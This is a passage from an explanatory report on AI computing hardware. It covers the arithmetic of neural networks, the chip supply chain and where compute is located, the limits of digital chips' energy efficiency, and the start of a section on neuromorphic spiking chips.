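# Neuromorphic, optical and quantum hardware and the future supply and location of AI computing

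## How AI computing is made, powered and located today

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs almost entirely on digital silicon chips. A few companies design these chips, a single company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the advanced ones, and most of them are installed in data centres in the United States. Three other kinds of hardware might take over some of this computing: neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of the brain; optical processors, which calculate with light; and quantum computers. Whether any of them could change who supplies AI computing by 2046, or where it happens, depends first on what the computing consists of.

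### The arithmetic of a neural network

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer holds a table of numbers, its weights. The layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies the table by the list and hands the result to the next layer. Engineers call this operation matrix-vector multiplication. With two rows of three weights and a list of three inputs it looks like this:

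$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 7 comes from multiplying each weight in the top row by the matching input and adding the results: 2×4 + (−1)×1 + 0×2. The bottom row gives 1×4 + 3×1 + 0.5×2 = 8. Together, the two rows take six multiplications and four additions. Between layers, the network applies a small extra step, such as turning negative numbers into zero. Without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single table of weights.

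Real networks differ from this example mostly in size. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. GPT-3 uses every weight for every token, so each token takes about 175 billion multiplications and as many additions. Language models also perform a second kind of multiplication, attention, which compares the tokens of a text with one another. The amount of computation in attention grows with the square of the text's length. Both tables it multiplies are newly computed rather than stored weights, so attention is poorly suited to hardware that saves energy by keeping the weights fixed in place.

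In training, a program feeds examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and sends that error back through the layers to adjust each weight. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly as many as it would take to write 900 billion tokens, and used an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged. A single answer takes little computation, but the work continues as long as people use the model, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that an operator can run many copies at once.

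An AI accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, with many small multiplying circuits that work in parallel. The most common accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), originally designed for video games. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in the same package, where it holds the weights and feeds them to the multiplying circuits. A cluster is a group of accelerators that work as one machine. The clusters behind the largest AI projects contain tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

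Memory often holds these machines back more than arithmetic does. Patel and Singh use a standard formula, the roofline model, to show why:

$$\text{speed} = \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

Here *P* is the chip's peak number of operations per second, *B* is the number of bytes its memory delivers per second, and *I* is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads. When a model writes an answer for one user, the chip reads each weight from memory, uses it in one multiplication and one addition, and doesn't need it again until the next token. With one-byte weights, *I* is therefore 2. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and a memory that delivers 3 trillion bytes per second (round numbers, for illustration) would manage 6 trillion operations per second, under 1% of its peak. Operators can get closer to the peak by using each reading of the weights for many users,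 but the chip must also re-read each user's key-value cache, a working record of the conversation, at every token.

A chip reads the user's whole prompt in parallel and reuses each weight many times, so the speed of its arithmetic limits how fast it can read. A device that only multiplied faster would help a lot with reading prompts and with training, but much less with writing answers.

The usual measure of energy efficiency is TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt. One TOPS/W corresponds to one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation. The figure means little unless the precision of the numbers is also given. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput. The figure also depends on which components are counted. Core-level efficiency covers only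 the computing element, while system-level efficiency includes memory, cooling and everything else that draws power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that an AI data centre, even one using ordinary chips, draws about twice the rated power of its accelerators, so a chip rated at 2 TOPS/W delivers about 1 at the level of the building. Efficiency claims for new hardware are very often core-level figures.

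### From design to electricity

The supply chain starts with design, where Nvidia leads. Its chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, against 25.4% for Google, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. Much of the profit also lies in design. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data estimates that an Nvidia B200, a flagship chip of 2024, costs about $6,400 to produce, compared with the $30,000 to $40,000 price that Nvidia's chief executive had announced. Nvidia could therefore cut its prices a great deal if a newcomer offered a cheaper kind of chip.

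Most chip designers own no factories. Google, for example, sets the architecture of its tensor processing units (TPUs), and the American firm Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and places the manufacturing orders. Those orders go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), as do Nvidia's, Amazon's and AMD's. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips that need the leading-edge (newest and finest) manufacturing process. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. Huawei has its chips made through a separate supply chain because American export controls cut it off from TSMC.

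High-bandwidth memory comes from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the shortage to last through at least the end of 2027, according to Patel and Singh. The constraint is more severe for China. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated Huawei's output for the year at less than 4% of Nvidia's by computing power, and projected that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei had no access to foreign memory.

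The next step is packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. The memory makers ship their product to TSMC for packaging, so two successive steps run through the same firm. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks advanced packaging as a separate input, alongside advanced logic and memory. Any of the three can run short while the others are plentiful. An alternative processor that still needs HBM and TSMC's packaging would compete for the same supply as existing chips.

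Packaged chips then need to be connected to one another. Nvidia sells much of the networking equipment for its own chips, and networking brought in about $20 billion of its $131 billion in data-centre revenue from February to October 2025. Its newer accelerators mostly ship as a rack of 72 GPUs with the links already in place. Analysts estimated the price of such a rack at $2.6 million to $3.5 million for the B200 generation. Broadcom, which also works on TPUs, is the other large supplier of networking equipment.

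The finished machines go into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute (the processing power available to train and run AI models) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That is 45% of the world's data centres, according to Allianz Trade figures cited in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, but the country's share of AI compute is well above that.

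Electricity comes last. No firm dominates its supply, but a shortage can stop everything upstream. A single accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the peak demand of New York State. According to IEA figures reported by Patel and Singh, data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. They are projected to use around 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. Chips sit in warehouses if they have no grid connection, so a large saving in energy, if one of the new technologies delivered it, could change where AI runs as well as what it costs.

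### Who designs the installed compute, and where it sits

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips sold. The result is based on the chips' specifications and can mislead for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (November 2026) found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. These estimates are still the best public numbers, but for most of them the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom.

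Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025, in these units:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Google has been gaining since. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs through Broadcom doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 800,000 chips. The shift looks sharper when measured by number of chips. On 1 December 2026 the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecast that worldwide accelerator shipments would rise from 15.8 million in 2026 to 26 million in 2027, and that Nvidia's share of the units would drop to 33.1%. According to 聯合新聞網's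 Taiwanese news report *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, DIGITIMES analysts expect the drop because large customers are turning to their own chips and new American export rules shut off sales that had reached China indirectly. Nvidia's share of compute would be higher than its share of units, since its chips are on average more powerful than its rivals'.

Stanford HAI puts the total installed stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, with over 60% from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips alone had since reached 18.3 million H100-equivalents by the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Economics figures based on Epoch AI's data and cited in Business Today's *Nvidia after Jensen Huang*. If Nvidia's share was still near two-thirds, the world total by then was around 28 million.

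AI computing is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI traced chips through customs records and found that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, reports from the same data that the American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on GPU clusters rather than customs data, put about three-quarters of AI compute in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. Both methods show the United States in the lead, but China's share remains uncertain. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents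 were smuggled into China through 2025.

The Federal Reserve (2026) expects planned expansions to keep the United States ahead in AI computing through 2030, with notable growth in several economies in Asia and the Middle East. Countries that used to be strong in scientific supercomputing have mostly fallen behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan now play marginal roles in AI supercomputers.

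### Three alternatives, and a test for them

A neuromorphic chip copies some feature of the brain. Some designs compute with brief electrical spikes and stay idle when nothing changes. Others use in-memory computing, which does the multiplication inside the memory that stores the weights, to reduce the time and energy spent moving data.

An optical processor uses light to multiply matrices. It encodes the inputs in light beams, alters the beams with components that represent the weights, and measures the result. An optical link, by contrast, only carries data between ordinary electronic chips. The two technologies share components and often investors, but they face different obstacles.

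A quantum computer stores information in quantum states and uses interference between them to solve certain problems in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Its physical units make frequent errors, so a useful machine must combine many of them to make each reliable unit. It is still unclear whether AI workloads contain enough problems suited to quantum computers.

Patel and Singh judge neuromorphic and photonic (optical) computing promising but not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest AI models. The six families of accelerator they survey do not include quantum computers.

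In this report, a new technology reshapes AI computing if, by 2046, it provides at least a tenth of newly installed AI compute or changes which places or firms supply depends on. The threshold applies to new installations because the total stock includes chips from earlier years and would show a change later. The sales needed to reach a tenth rise as the market grows. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Based on figures for late 2025, a technology needed sales of about 450,000 H100-equivalents a quarter to reach a tenth. A year later, at that rate of growth, it would need more than 1.1 million.

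Google's TPU shows that a challenger to the GPU can gain a large share of new compute, and that little else may change when it does. The TPU accounts for well over a tenth of new compute, but it is a digital chip made in the same Taiwanese factories as GPUs, and it uses the same kind of memory. AMD and Amazon, with billions of dollars behind them, each had about a twentieth at the end of 2025. Spiking and quantum hardware does not perform dense 8-bit arithmetic, so its share is more fairly measured by how much AI work it does that would otherwise have needed digital accelerators. Optical links do not perform multiplications, so they can meet the definition only by changing where the industry gets its supplies.

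The supply, location and control of AI hardware can each change without the others. Supply means who makes the hardware and where. TSMC's factories in Arizona, for example, move part of production to another country but keep it within the same firm. Location means where the machines run, and control means who can decide what they are used for, which may be the owner, a tenant or a government. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The same source reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But they also rent machines abroad, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rentals made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026.

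Governments can influence AI computing because the hardware is physical and few firms can make it. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, since officials can detect it, measure it and keep people from getting it. A new kind of chip could weaken government control if many factories could make it, even if all the chips went into the data centres that Amazon and Microsoft already run. A chip that used little enough power to run large models in an ordinary office would spread the machines out, but if TSMC made it, the world would depend on Taiwan as much as before.

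## How much more efficient ordinary AI chips can still become

Digital AI chips improve every year, so a new kind of hardware has to beat the chips on sale when it reaches the market, not today's. How much better those chips will be depends on where an AI machine uses energy now and how much of that use engineers can still eliminate.

### Where the energy goes

In December 2025 Epoch AI worked out how a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems divides its electricity at peak load. For each watt that the GPUs draw, the other parts of the servers (ordinary processors, storage, links between chips) draw another 0.53. Network switches and management computers add 14% to the servers' total, and cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion add 40% to the combined total. The building therefore draws 2.44 watts (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4) for each watt at the GPU. The GPUs take about 41% of the electricity,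 the rest of the servers 22%, other computing equipment 9%, and cooling, lighting and conversion losses 29%.

These shares come from specifications rather than measurements, and other estimates of the GPUs' share are higher. According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the IEA puts it at 50% to 60% in the largest cloud companies' data centres. Estimates for a single server are closer to each other. Ding, Antepara and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput*, describe a server whose four older A100 GPUs account for 1,600 of its 2,340 watts, or 68%, and Epoch AI's factor of 1.53 implies 65%.

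The share of a GPU's power that goes to memory depends on the program it runs. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two extreme programs on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, which has the same arithmetic circuits and about twice the memory bandwidth. When an H100 multiplied large matrices, it drew up to 700 watts, of which memory took only 100 to 110, or about 15%. When it mostly streamed data from memory, it drew around 350 watts, of which memory took 125, or 36%. On the H200, memory took 220 watts out of 550 in the streaming test. The H100's processor still drew about 225 watts in that test while doing very little arithmetic, so moving data across a chip and keeping its circuits switched on use a lot of power by themselves.

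On an H100, reading one 16-bit weight from high-bandwidth memory takes about 187 picojoules, while multiplying by it and adding the result takes about 1. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses the measured values behind these estimates, which are 11.68 picojoules for each bit read and 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit operation. A server would have to use each weight it reads for about 180 users at a time before the arithmetic took as much energy as the reading.

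Vartziotis and colleagues conclude that arithmetic uses the most energy for short and moderate answers, and that re-reading the key-value cache catches up as answers grow longer. Their totals come within 5% to 27% of measured values for four model sizes, but their split between arithmetic and memory is less reliable. They count six operations per weight for each token, the usual figure for training, whereas generating a token takes two. The factors they fitted to the measurements also assign almost no energy to reading the weights.

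On-chip memory (SRAM) falls between these two in energy use. Slides from Stanford reproduce a well-known table for an older manufacturing process, and the table's ratios are still useful. A 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules. Fetching a number takes 6 from the nearest registers, 10, 20 and 100 from the three levels of on-chip memory, and 1,300 to 2,600 from off-chip memory. More SRAM avoids some off-chip fetches, but *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) points out that it also significantly raises the energy a chip uses just by being on.

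By a rough calculation, the multiplying circuits in an H100 use at most about a fifth of the chip's energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that a 16-bit operation takes roughly 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). At full speed, the chip uses 700 watts for about a quadrillion such operations a second, or about 700 femtojoules each.

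### Why smaller transistors no longer do the work

A digital chip uses energy mostly when it charges and discharges its transistors and the wires between them. Each switch costs about

$$E = C V^2$$

where *C* is the capacitance (how much charge the part holds per volt) and *V* is the supply voltage. For decades manufacturers reduced both together, so each generation did far more computing on the same power. CMOS, the standard silicon technology of digital chips, now runs at about 0.7 volts and has stayed near there, because a transistor never switches off completely. At room temperature, its current changes at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts on its control terminal. A chip with a very low voltage either leaks all the time or switches too weakly to drive the next transistor. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical circuits need 0.2 volts to limit leakage and another 0.3 to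 deliver enough current. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the energy per switch, but nobody could repeat the step.

The energy used by wires is also hard to reduce. Their capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in every industry roadmap from 2007 to 2022, so they only save energy by getting shorter. In the 2022 roadmap, the projected spacing between transistor gates shrinks from 48 nanometres in the 3-nanometre process to 38 by 2037, a reduction of about a fifth.

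New manufacturing processes still improve efficiency a little. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, note that the capacitance of transistors keeps falling, and calculate that one of the most advanced types now takes only 30 to 50 attojoules (millionths of a picojoule) to switch. But a digital circuit needs thousands of switches and the wiring between them for one multiplication and addition, which brings the total to 0.1 to 5 picojoules.

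So most of the recent progress has come from changes other than smaller transistors. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reported in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) that the company's chips became 1,250 times more efficient at running neural networks in twelve years. Smaller transistors contributed a factor of only 2.5 to 3. Shortening number formats from 32 bits to 4 contributed a factor of 16 to 32, and skipping multiplications by zero contributed about 2.

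Another factor of about 12.5 came from instructions that do more work at once. In Dally's example, which uses an older manufacturing process, fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes 30 picojoules, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules that a single operation uses. A modern matrix instruction does 160 picojoules of arithmetic for the same 30 picojoules of overhead, so removing the overhead entirely would save less than a fifth of the instruction's energy.

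A 1,250-fold gain over twelve years is about 81% a year. Excluding the gain from shorter number formats, it is 36% to 44% a year.

### Estimates of the remaining headroom

Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, argue that digital chips are approaching an energy floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation. They list the H100 at 5.65 TOPS/W, or 177 femtojoules per operation, so by their figures digital chips can become less than twice as efficient as the H100. The H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications.

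Nvidia has already built a test chip that uses about 10 femtojoules per operation (95.6 TOPS/W, according to Dally's slides), so 100 femtojoules can't be a physical limit on all digital arithmetic. The chip reached that figure with 4-bit numbers, half of them zero, at only 0.46 volts. Its core was also just 0.15 square millimetres and had none of the memory and networking that surround a data-centre GPU.

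Katti and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues as one source for the floor, but that paper's own estimate is about thirty times lower at 16 bits. Ho and colleagues start from physics rather than from existing products. They add up the energy of the transistors and the wires that switch in one operation:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

*Q<sub>S</sub>* is the heat from one transistor switch and *N<sub>T</sub>* is the number of switches. For the wires, *C<sub>L</sub>* is the capacitance per metre, *L* the average length, *N* the number of wires and *V* the voltage. The calculation uses a range for each quantity, from today's practice to the best that physics plausibly allows. The voltage, for example, runs from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and the number of switches from 30 to 3,000 for a 4-bit operation. The midpoints of the ranges, on a logarithmic scale, give about 0.05 femtojoules each for the transistors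 and the wires. Drawing many random combinations from the ranges gives a central estimate of 0.2 femtojoules.

The energy a simple multiplier uses grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation would take sixteen times as much as a 4-bit one, or 3.4 femtojoules. That is 207 times as efficient as an H100. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five either way, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times. The only wires the estimate includes are the short ones near the arithmetic, so it leaves out traffic to external memory. It limits what digital arithmetic can gain, and a whole machine will gain less unless its memory improves as fast.

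Mamaluy and colleagues are more pessimistic about digital logic. They want a new class of hardware that uses 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, and argue that even the most efficient 8-bit digital circuit only just gets down to the upper end of that range. They estimate that current accelerators use 10 to 100 picojoules per operation across the whole system. An H100 running at its peak uses only about 1.7 picojoules, including Epoch AI's overheads for the building, so the 10 to 100 picojoule estimate fits chips that spend most of their time waiting for data.

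| Source | Energy per operation | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at its peak | 700 fJ | 16-bit, whole chip |
| Katti and colleagues | about 100 fJ | floor for digital chips, precision not given |
| Mamaluy and colleagues | about 100 fJ | leanest 8-bit multiply-and-add, logic only |
| Dally's test chip | about 10 fJ | 4-bit, small core, measured |
| Ho and colleagues | 3.4 fJ (16-bit), 0.2 fJ (4-bit) | theoretical limit, arithmetic only |

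Most of the disagreement disappears when the estimates use the same precision and boundaries. By the square rule, the test chip's 10 femtojoules at 4 bits would be about 170 at 16 bits, only four times better than the H100. The 100-femtojoule floor fairly describes where conventional designs at conventional voltages are heading. Ho and colleagues' much lower limit would require voltages and wiring that no factory can yet deliver in volume.

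### What precision, specialisation and memory can add

Shorter number formats have produced the largest efficiency gains so far, but little further gain is left. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below the 4 and 8 bits now in common use. Engineers can compress stored weights to 3 or 4 bits with little loss, but Patel and Singh explain why the numbers that pass between layers are harder to compress. In models with more than roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few of these values are around a hundred times larger than the rest, and a short format can't represent both the large and the small ones well.

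Specialised digital chips can still remove some overhead. Ho and colleagues divide the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it performs per clock tick and get about 148,000 transistors per operation. Even if only a third of these are used for those operations, that is about ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs. Specialisation has so far removed only part of this excess. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Meta's in-house MTIA chip at 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100.

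Memory probably offers larger efficiency gains. From the H100 to the H200, the rated memory bandwidth doubled while the power needed to use it fully rose from about 350 to 550 watts, so each byte took about a fifth less energy. But Ujeniya and colleagues found that the H100 was slightly better at pure matrix multiplication under the same power limit, because the H200's memory left less power for its processor.

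Stacking memory closer to the logic could bring much larger efficiency gains. *Sangam* (2025), a design that places digital logic beside memory in the same package, used about a tenth of the energy of an H100 in simulations of a language model with 7 billion weights, except when a long prompt had a short answer, where arithmetic matters most. In-memory computing goes further by doing arithmetic inside the memory itself.

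Dally expects another factor of 10 from using better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data. He expects a further factor of 10 to 100 from smaller and more specialised models, but any rival hardware able to run them would also benefit.

Operators can save energy even with existing chips by running them at lower power. In tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, each 100-watt step from 500 to 700 watts made matrix multiplication only about 10% faster. Running at 500 watts instead of 700 would therefore deliver about 16% more work per joule, but the same workload would require more chips.

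### What a better multiplier does for the whole machine

Suppose a machine uses one unit of energy, and a share *f* of it goes to arithmetic. A new device does the same arithmetic with *s* times less energy. The remaining 1 − *f* doesn't change, so the machine now uses (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, and the total gain is

$$G = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists normally use to predict how much faster a program runs when one part of it speeds up.

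| Share of energy in arithmetic (*f*) | Device 10 times better | Device 100 times better | Device that uses no energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If arithmetic uses half of a machine's energy, a device that does arithmetic a hundred times more efficiently makes the whole machine only about twice as efficient, and a device that used no energy at all would add almost nothing more. If arithmetic uses 90% of the energy, the same hundredfold improvement makes the machine about nine times as efficient.

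The measurements above suggest which row applies. During dense matrix multiplication, about 85% of an H100's power goes to the processor rather than its memory. By Epoch AI's factors, GPUs draw about 57% of the power that reaches the computing equipment. Cooling power falls roughly in proportion to that power, so the calculation can omit it. Multiplying the two shares gives the processors 0.49 of the equipment's power, so a hundredfold better device would give an overall gain of 1.9 times.

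Even this estimate is generous, because it counts the processor's on-chip memory, control circuits and leakage as arithmetic. If the new device replaced only the multiplying circuits, *f* would be about 0.12 and the gain about 1.1. The gain would be smaller still for a machine that generates answers, because it spends more of its energy on memory.

A share of 0.9 is possible only if the device also takes over most of the work of storing and moving data. Optical links could cut the networking part of that work, but not the rest.

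New devices also need extra parts that use energy, such as lasers or converters between analog and digital signals. If these parts used a tenth of the original machine's energy, the ninefold gain in the bottom row would drop to less than fivefold. This is why core-level and system-level efficiency claims for the same device can differ so much.

### How fast the target moves

Published estimates of how fast AI chips are currently becoming more efficient range from about 30% to 40% a year. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview says leading chips become roughly 40% more efficient each year, but it also says their efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which works out to 29% a year. The same overview lists Nvidia's B200 of 2024 as doing about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of 32% a year. A planner could reasonably assume 30% as the cautious case and 40%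 as the demanding one.

Small annual gains compound quickly:

$$1.3^{10} \approx 14 \qquad 1.4^{10} \approx 29$$

Suppose a start-up has a prototype that makes a whole system ten times as efficient as the best digital system today. If digital systems improve by 30% a year and the product takes five years to reach customers, its lead will have shrunk to 2.7 times. After ten years, digital systems would have improved 14-fold and overtaken it. To be ten times as efficient as digital systems in 2036, the start-up's product would need to be about 140 times as efficient as today's best, or about 290 times if digital systems improve by 40% a year. Alternatively, the start-up could keep its lead by improving as fast as digital chips from the first demonstration onward, which means releasing new generations at a similar pace.

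These rates describe arithmetic at peak speed, and useful output has been rising faster. In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, Nvidia claims that its Blackwell generation produces up to 50 times more tokens per megawatt than the previous one, Hopper, when running the DeepSeek-R1 model, and claims up to 10 times more again for Rubin, which follows Blackwell. These are a vendor's best cases, and the gains come from a combination of shorter numbers, faster memory and faster links between GPUs. Even so, a buyer will compare a new device with the vendor's whole rack, so beating a single GPU at arithmetic won't be enough to show that the device is better.

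Energy savings alone may not persuade buyers either. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 costing $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cutting that by 90% would save $2,700, which Nvidia could match with a 9% discount. The saving is worth far more where the power supply limits how many chips an operator can install. This is increasingly common as data centres grow. The power of the computing equipment in the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

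Ordinary AI chips may stop becoming more efficient before 2046. If their efficiency improved by 30% a year from the H100 of 2022, they would by about 2042 reach the 207-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimate is possible. At 40% a year, they would reach it around 2038. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the first date could fall between about 2036 and 2048. A US Department of Energy roadmap, which Mamaluy and colleagues cite, aims for faster progress, with a 100-fold gain in ten years (58% a year) and a 1,000-fold gain in twenty (41% a year). Although the twenty-year goal requires a lower annual rate, it is at the very top of the range that Ho and colleagues consider likely for digital arithmetic.

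## Neuromorphic chips: computing with spikes and inside memory

Neuromorphic chips are designed to cut the energy that AI machines use to move data, either by using spikes or by computing inside or right beside the memory. One chip can do both, but the two approaches have different problems.

### The argument from the brain

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. Riaz gives two reasons for this low power use in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*. Neurons use energy only where and when a signal requires it, and synapses, the junctions between neurons, both store and process information, so the brain doesn't have to fetch data from elsewhere.

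Katti and colleagues cite estimates that the grey matter of the cortex uses about 3 watts, of which 1.67 go to communication and only 0.05 to computation. Even in the brain, signalling uses far more energy than arithmetic, so a chip that copied only the brain's low-energy arithmetic would leave most of the energy use unaddressed.

Machines with brain-like circuits need far more power than the brain's 20 watts. The largest that Intel (2024) has built, Hala Point, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 of the company's Loihi 2 chips and draws up to 2,600 watts. Scaled up to the brain's 86 billion neurons, it would draw about 194 kilowatts, almost 10,000 times as much as a brain. Intel says it can run its neurons 20 times faster than biological ones, which would cut that ratio to about 500 for the same amount of activity. The Chinese machine Darwin Monkey needs less than half as much power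 per neuron as Hala Point.

Katti and colleagues treat the brain as a useful benchmark but not as a target. A chip that matched its neuron count and power might not match its abilities, because nobody yet knows which features of biology matter for intelligence. The brain runs on 20 watts, so some kind of very low-power information processing is physically possible. Whether silicon can run a language model on so little power depends on the two mechanisms, spikes and computing inside memory.

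### Spikes, and when they save energy

The standard model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps one running number, its membrane potential *V*, and updates it at every time step:

$$V_t = \lambda V_{t-1} + \sum_i w_i s_{i,t}$$

Here *s<sub>i,t</sub>* is 1 if input *i* sent a spike at step *t* and 0 if it didn't, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of that input, and λ is a number slightly below 1 that makes the potential leak away. When *V* reaches a threshold θ, the neuron sends its own spike and *V* drops by θ.

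Take θ = 1, λ = 0.9 and an input with a weight of 0.6. A spike at step 1 raises *V* to 0.6. Nothing arrives at step 2, and *V* falls to 0.54. A second spike at step 3 raises *V* to 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.09, so the neuron fires and *V* drops by θ to 0.09.

Since a spike is either present or absent, the chip never has to multiply. It adds up the weights of the inputs that fired and skips the others. If a neuron has 4,096 inputs and 5% of them fire in a given step, it needs about 205 additions instead of 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions. Engineers call this event-driven operation. Each Loihi 2 chip has 120 small cores that store their neurons' state and weights in local memory and send one another only non-zero messages.

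One spike carries little information, so many spiking networks encode a value as the number of times a neuron fires over *T* time steps. In four steps a neuron can fire between zero and four times, which gives five levels. An ordinary network would send the same value once, as a 3-bit number.

The extra time steps are where the saving can disappear. Suppose that fetching weights from memory dominates the energy cost, that *N* weights feed each neuron, and that each fetch costs *E<sub>w</sub>*. An ordinary network fetches every weight once. A spiking network fetches a weight each time its input fires, which happens *T* × *r* times on average if *r* is the share of inputs that fire in a step. The ratio of the two costs is

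$$\frac{E_{\text{spiking}}}{E_{\text{ordinary}}} = \frac{N\,T\,r\,E_w}{N\,E_w} = T\,r$$

The spiking network has an advantage only if *T* × *r* is below 1. With four steps, its neurons must fire less than 25% of the time. With 32 steps, which some accurate spiking networks use, the limit falls to about 3%.

This comparison favors spiking networks because it assumes that the ordinary network fetches weights even for inputs that are zero, which many chips skip. Any input that isn't zero has to send at least one spike over the *T* steps, and every spike triggers a fetch. On weight fetches alone, then, a spiking network can at best tie with an ordinary one that skips its zeros. Any advantage has to come from using less energy per operation, since a spiking network adds instead of multiplying and sends one bit instead of several.

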